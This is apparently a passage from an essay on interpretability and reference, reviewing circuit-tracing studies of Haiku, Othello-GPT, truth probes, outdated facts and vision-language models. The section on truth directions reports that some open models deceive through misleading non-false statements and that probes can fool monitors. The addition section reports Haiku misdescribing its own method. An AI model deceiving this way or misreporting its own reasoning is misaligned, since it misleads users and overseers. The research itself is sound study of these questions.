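The gap is easier to see when a prompt contains several facts. "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" and "Greg lives in France and Anna lives in Italy" could activate the same four features, one for each person and country, although they state different facts. Feng and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a series of probes. Some identify the names and countries, and another matches each name to its country, using a part of the activation space where the vectors for connected items share their values. The probes output a list of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method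 works only for relations the researchers chose in advance.

Circuit tracing doesn't need such a list, but a standard graph takes attention patterns as given, and the model may use attention to link Greg with Italy. To turn the graph into an entry in a thought log, a researcher would have to show which features belong together, and then whether the model is asserting the combined content, pursuing it as a goal, or only repeating what someone else said.

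## Do traced circuits track the things they are named after?

A log of a model's attitudes would mislead its readers if the logged features followed the wording of texts and not the facts. Wording and facts usually go together, because people who write about Dallas tend to write about Texas too. Researchers can separate them by changing the words while the fact stays the same, or by changing a feature without changing the words. Lindsey and colleagues did both with Haiku. Their experiments can't establish which theory of reference is right, but they show what a feature's activity depends on and how false answers arise.

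### Moving Dallas to another state

The word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", so the "Texas" features must be responding to something else. Lindsey and colleagues found several, each responding to a different kind of Texas-related context and none specific to Dallas or Austin. The "capital" group was just as varied, with some features responding to the English word and one responding to phrases for "capital city" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German.

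Haiku normally gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, and the leading answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of New York and California. The "say a capital" features hardly changed, which explains why Haiku still named a state capital. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. Haiku therefore seems to handle the place separately from the kind of answer.

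The swap with California was one of five. Each time, the researchers suppressed "Texas" and injected features from a prompt about another place:

| Features injected | Injection strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

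The prompt still mentioned Dallas and asked about a state, so its wording alone doesn't easily explain the answer "Beijing". The later steps seem to find the capital of whatever place the middle features represent. But the last three swaps needed much stronger injections, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states fit this circuit less naturally. At eight times the strength, the "China" features might also promote "Beijing" directly, without the "capital" step. Suppressing "say a capital" during the same swap would test this.

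The swaps also show that a step can work correctly and still lead to a false answer. When the swapped features place Dallas in China, the next step correctly gives China's capital, Beijing, so the mistake is in those features. If Haiku placed a city in the wrong state without interference, a graph could locate the error in the same way. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" could produce it even if the "Texas" step failed.

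In another case, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that also appeared in the graph. This was a textbook case, so it provides little evidence about difficult diagnoses.

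### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Translating a prompt changes its words but keeps its meaning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for small size and for antonyms lead to features for large size, while separate features represent the language. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so the shared features did not contribute equally to each answer.

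The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect the prompt's language, and Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

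Features taken from English worked in French and Chinese, which is strong evidence that they are not tied to English words. But the synonym features had to be raised to six times their usual activation. Many features at the word "small" seemed to respond only to the word itself, and the researchers chose the features with the most influence on the answer. The step from "antonym" to "large" also depends partly on where attention heads attend, which these graphs don't show.

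A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each layer, the researchers measured the Jaccard similarity between the features active in a paragraph and those active in its translation, then compared it with the similarity between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the middle layers were the most independent of language. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than a smaller model's, especially between English and Chinese. English still has a special position, since the multilingual "say large" features often promote the English word more strongly than its translations.

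A feature that works in three languages can't be tracking the spelling or grammar of just one. It could still be tracking what writers in all three say, including their mistakes. If they repeat the same myth, a shared feature would reproduce it in every language. Comparing a model's errors across languages could therefore help locate their source, because a fault in a shared feature should cause errors in all the languages, while a fault in a language-specific feature should affect only one.

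### When a familiar name passes for knowledge

The clearest natural error in the study involves features for what Haiku knows. Haiku completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the text was given without the usual chat format. When asked the same thing as an assistant, it replied that it could find no record of such a person.

The graph for the second reply suggests that declining is the default. Features that respond to the chat format activate "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. With a famous name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, so Haiku can answer.

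To test this, the researchers activated the "known" features on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed "known answer" on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer. The interventions also had to be strong compared with normal activations, as in other experiments on Haiku.

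The same circuit can fail without any intervention. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, it answered that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy when the researchers strongly suppressed these features.

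The feature was inaccurate in Karpathy's case if "known answer" means that the answer is available, but accurate if it means only that the name is familiar. On the second reading, the error was that familiarity switched off the default. On a teleological theory, the correct reading depends on what training selected the feature to do. Fine-tuning that rewards correct answers would favour a signal that the answer is available, but a signal of familiarity would often work nearly as well, because models usually learn facts along with the names that appear often in their training data.

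Researchers could distinguish between these two readings by testing common names with few facts attached and rare names with one well-documented fact. Until someone does this, "familiar name" is the safer label. A monitor that relied on the "known answer" label would have approved the false claim about Karpathy.

### Boards and maps

Before attribution graphs, some of the best-known evidence that models track facts came from boards and maps that researchers recovered from activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could still read the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the edited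 board.

The first probes to recover the board state were non-linear. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that linear probes also work if they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model represented the board linearly, but earlier linear probes had used the wrong labels.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to estimate the locations of places and the dates of people and events from Llama 2's activations. The probes give weaker evidence than the Othello edits that the model uses this information, because a probe can find information that plays no part in the answer. Writers also tend to mention nearby places together, so a model might acquire a rough map just by learning which names occur near one another.

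In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes included streets that do not exist, and their performance dropped when detours forced them off the usual routes. A model can therefore do very well on ordinary cases even when its implied map is incoherent.

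Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The list of moves determines the board, so a model that tracks the text correctly can work out every fact about the game. Texts about Texas, by contrast, can be incomplete or wrong.

### Where a direction for truth comes from

A direction for truth would be especially useful because it could apply to statements on any subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods for finding one and concluded that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on plain statements did badly on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann also saw a conceptual obstacle, which is that a probe may learn a property that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed.

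According to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post that summarises the paper, we should expect models to track the truth in many contexts because it helps them achieve other goals.

Even a perfect truth probe would not be a complete lie detector. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive by making misleading statements that are not false. Probes are also sometimes more accurate than models' own answers, which led some researchers to conclude that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other ways that probes and answers could come to disagree.

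In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked why a model trained to predict text would have a truth direction. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first false claim can predict the second one better.

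They tested the idea on artificial texts, each made of two subjects with an attribute after each, such as "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 512 attributes. A model that ignores the first pair has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.80 every time. A model that checks the first pair can raise this to nearly 1 in correct texts and lower it to about 0.002 in random ones. With a very large number of attributes, the average saving in bits is

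saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 0.72 in this example and reaches its maximum of 1 when ρ is 0.5.

Their one-layer model checks a pair by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. In simplified form, it adds the difference to the residual stream:

r = u_memorised − u_read

If the pair is correct, the two vectors cancel and r is zero. If not, r remains in the stream. Suppose the stream also contains the vector for the second subject's memorised attribute, and that all three vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The stream's length is then 1 after a correct pair and √3, or about 1.73, after a wrong one. Normalisation divides by this length, so a wrong pair lowers the score for the second attribute from 1 to 0.58, the same as the score for the first subject's memorised attribute. The model becomes less confident, and a linear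 probe can separate true from false.

The model has to memorise the pairs before the truth direction can appear. In one experiment with ρ at 0.99, it memorised them within 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on ordinary English sentences went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. Moving the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to make the correct answer more likely. This fits the hypothesis, but they present their small model as a proof of concept and don't claim that Llama uses the same mechanism.

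Their evidence that false statements cluster in real texts is less convincing. It comes from news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2% of the events were marked as certainly false, and pairs of such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would contain an event marked false even though the report is true.

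In the artificial texts, "true" means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject. The direction may therefore track how common a statement is, but facts about the world often explain why a statement is common. People who name Paris as the capital of France agree because they are describing the same country, while people who get it wrong are likely to give different answers. If errors are scattered like this, a direction that tracks agreement will also track truth, because the agreement comes from the facts.

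The false attributes in the artificial texts are random, which guarantees scattered errors, but real people often make the same mistake. For a popular myth, the theory predicts that the direction will mark the myth as true, at least if the correction is rare in the training texts. Ravfogel and colleagues' account therefore supports the direction's link to truth on subjects where people's mistakes vary, but gives a specific reason to distrust that link where many people share a mistake.

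### When the world changes and the weights do not

A model trained only on correct texts can still give a false answer later. Suppose a model's training texts end in June 2024, a month before Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the United Kingdom. In August, the model would still complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Rishi Sunak". Its weights have not changed, so the graph has the same features and edges as in June, and nothing in it shows that the answer is out of date.

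The features in this graph have not lost their referents. If they referred before the change, one still refers to Sunak and another to the office. Only the connection between them has become misleading. Other changes have different effects:

| What happens after training | Does the feature still refer? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A product's price rises | Yes, to the same product | The stated price is too low |
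| A city gets a new name | Yes, to the same city | The model uses the old name |
| A company closes | Yes, to the former company | The model describes it as still operating |
| An unrelated company takes over its name | Probably to the old company | Users are asking about the new one |

A feature can refer to something that no longer exists, just as people can talk about the dead. The Byzantine Empire ended in 1453, and Haiku's features for it still led to the right capital. In the last case, the feature still has a referent, but it no longer matches the referent of the user's word. A feature without any referent would be more like the one for the medieval king whom a monk invented, which never had one.

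A model may answer with an outdated fact even if it has learned the newer one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh et al., 2024) found that Llama 2 mostly answered with facts several years older than the latest in its training data. Models also seem to have parts that match facts to dates. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Yein Park et al., 2025) identified attention heads that matter mainly for questions about a particular year. Switching these heads off impaired recall of year-specific facts but left general abilities largely intact.

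A standard attribution graph takes the attention patterns of these heads as given, so it might show "prime minister" leading to "Sunak" without showing why the model chose him over someone from another year. To find out, researchers could trace the question with different dates in the prompt and swap the date features, as they swapped "Texas" for "California".

### Pictures as well as words

An image can give a model facts that aren't in any text, such as what is on a table today. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* examines whether images and text activate the same features in Gemma 3 4B. An encoder converts each image into 256 tokens, which the model's 34 layers process together with the words.

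Images and text share features only from about layer 20, where features begin to represent both what a thing looks like and what it means. Earlier features mostly belong to one kind of input, though the researchers found signs that simple things such as numerals may converge sooner. For a picture of Mars, the graph goes from a general visual feature for planets to more specific ones, and finally to a feature for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance.

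The researchers then suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. They ran this experiment on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so it is better evidence about that version than about Gemma itself.

Some features seem to follow appearance more than the kind of thing in the picture. A photograph of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar. A picture of Mars with no space shuttle in it activated a feature for space shuttles, probably because the two often appear together.

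The model made a more serious error when asked how many fingers were in a picture of a six-fingered hand. It answered five. The graph contained a path from the image, through features for the look of a hand, to the number five. The researchers found no feature for six objects in this graph, although other graphs had features for groups of three. They suspect that the encoder failed to pass on the count, but they can't rule out that the language model received it and didn't use it. In either case, the answer reflected the usual number of fingers on a hand instead of the number in the picture.

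Whether images bring features closer to things depends on the theory of reference. A photograph of Mars depends on light from the planet rather than a writer's description, so it gives the model a more direct source of information. But a model usually learns from captions which pictures go with the word "Mars". If training only rewards matching pictures to words, the objection that Coelho Mollo and Millière raise about CLIP applies here too. A shared feature shows that two kinds of input converge, but the model's answer can still be wrong about what is in front of the camera, as with the six-fingered hand. The study also covers only one model and relies on experts to group the features manually.

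### Several routes to one answer

Beckmann and Queloz read such findings optimistically. They divide understanding into three levels. At the first level, a model has a feature that unifies different descriptions of a thing. At the second, it connects features into facts and tracks how the world changes. At the third, it has found a compact rule that explains many facts.

The antonym features fit the first level well. The Dallas circuit fits the first half of the second level, because it connects a city to a state and the state to a capital. The second half is harder to satisfy, because a model with fixed weights can track a change, such as a new prime minister, only if someone reports it in the prompt.

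For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples for a long time and then suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if it had replaced the memorised examples with a general rule.

Haiku's addition features lie in between. The lookup feature for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 is a memorised entry, but Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku also uses it outside arithmetic. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, gives a publication year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku changed the year from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore tracks the same numerical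 relation in very different texts, although Haiku seems to have no general rule for adding digits.

Haiku's description of its own method is less reliable. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This answer follows the wording people use to explain addition in the training texts, not the computation shown in the graph.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that models, unlike people, use such different mechanisms in parallel, and that this affects how far we can trust them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, reject the argument that memorisation and shortcuts explain everything models do and that models therefore don't represent the world. Parallel mechanisms give them some support, since a model that uses a shortcut may also have a better mechanism. But finding the better mechanism doesn't show that it produced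 the answer.

On the Dallas prompt, the swap with California suggests that the route through the state was stronger than the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", at least when the researchers doubled the injected features. For a pair of names that occur together more often, the shortcut might be stronger.
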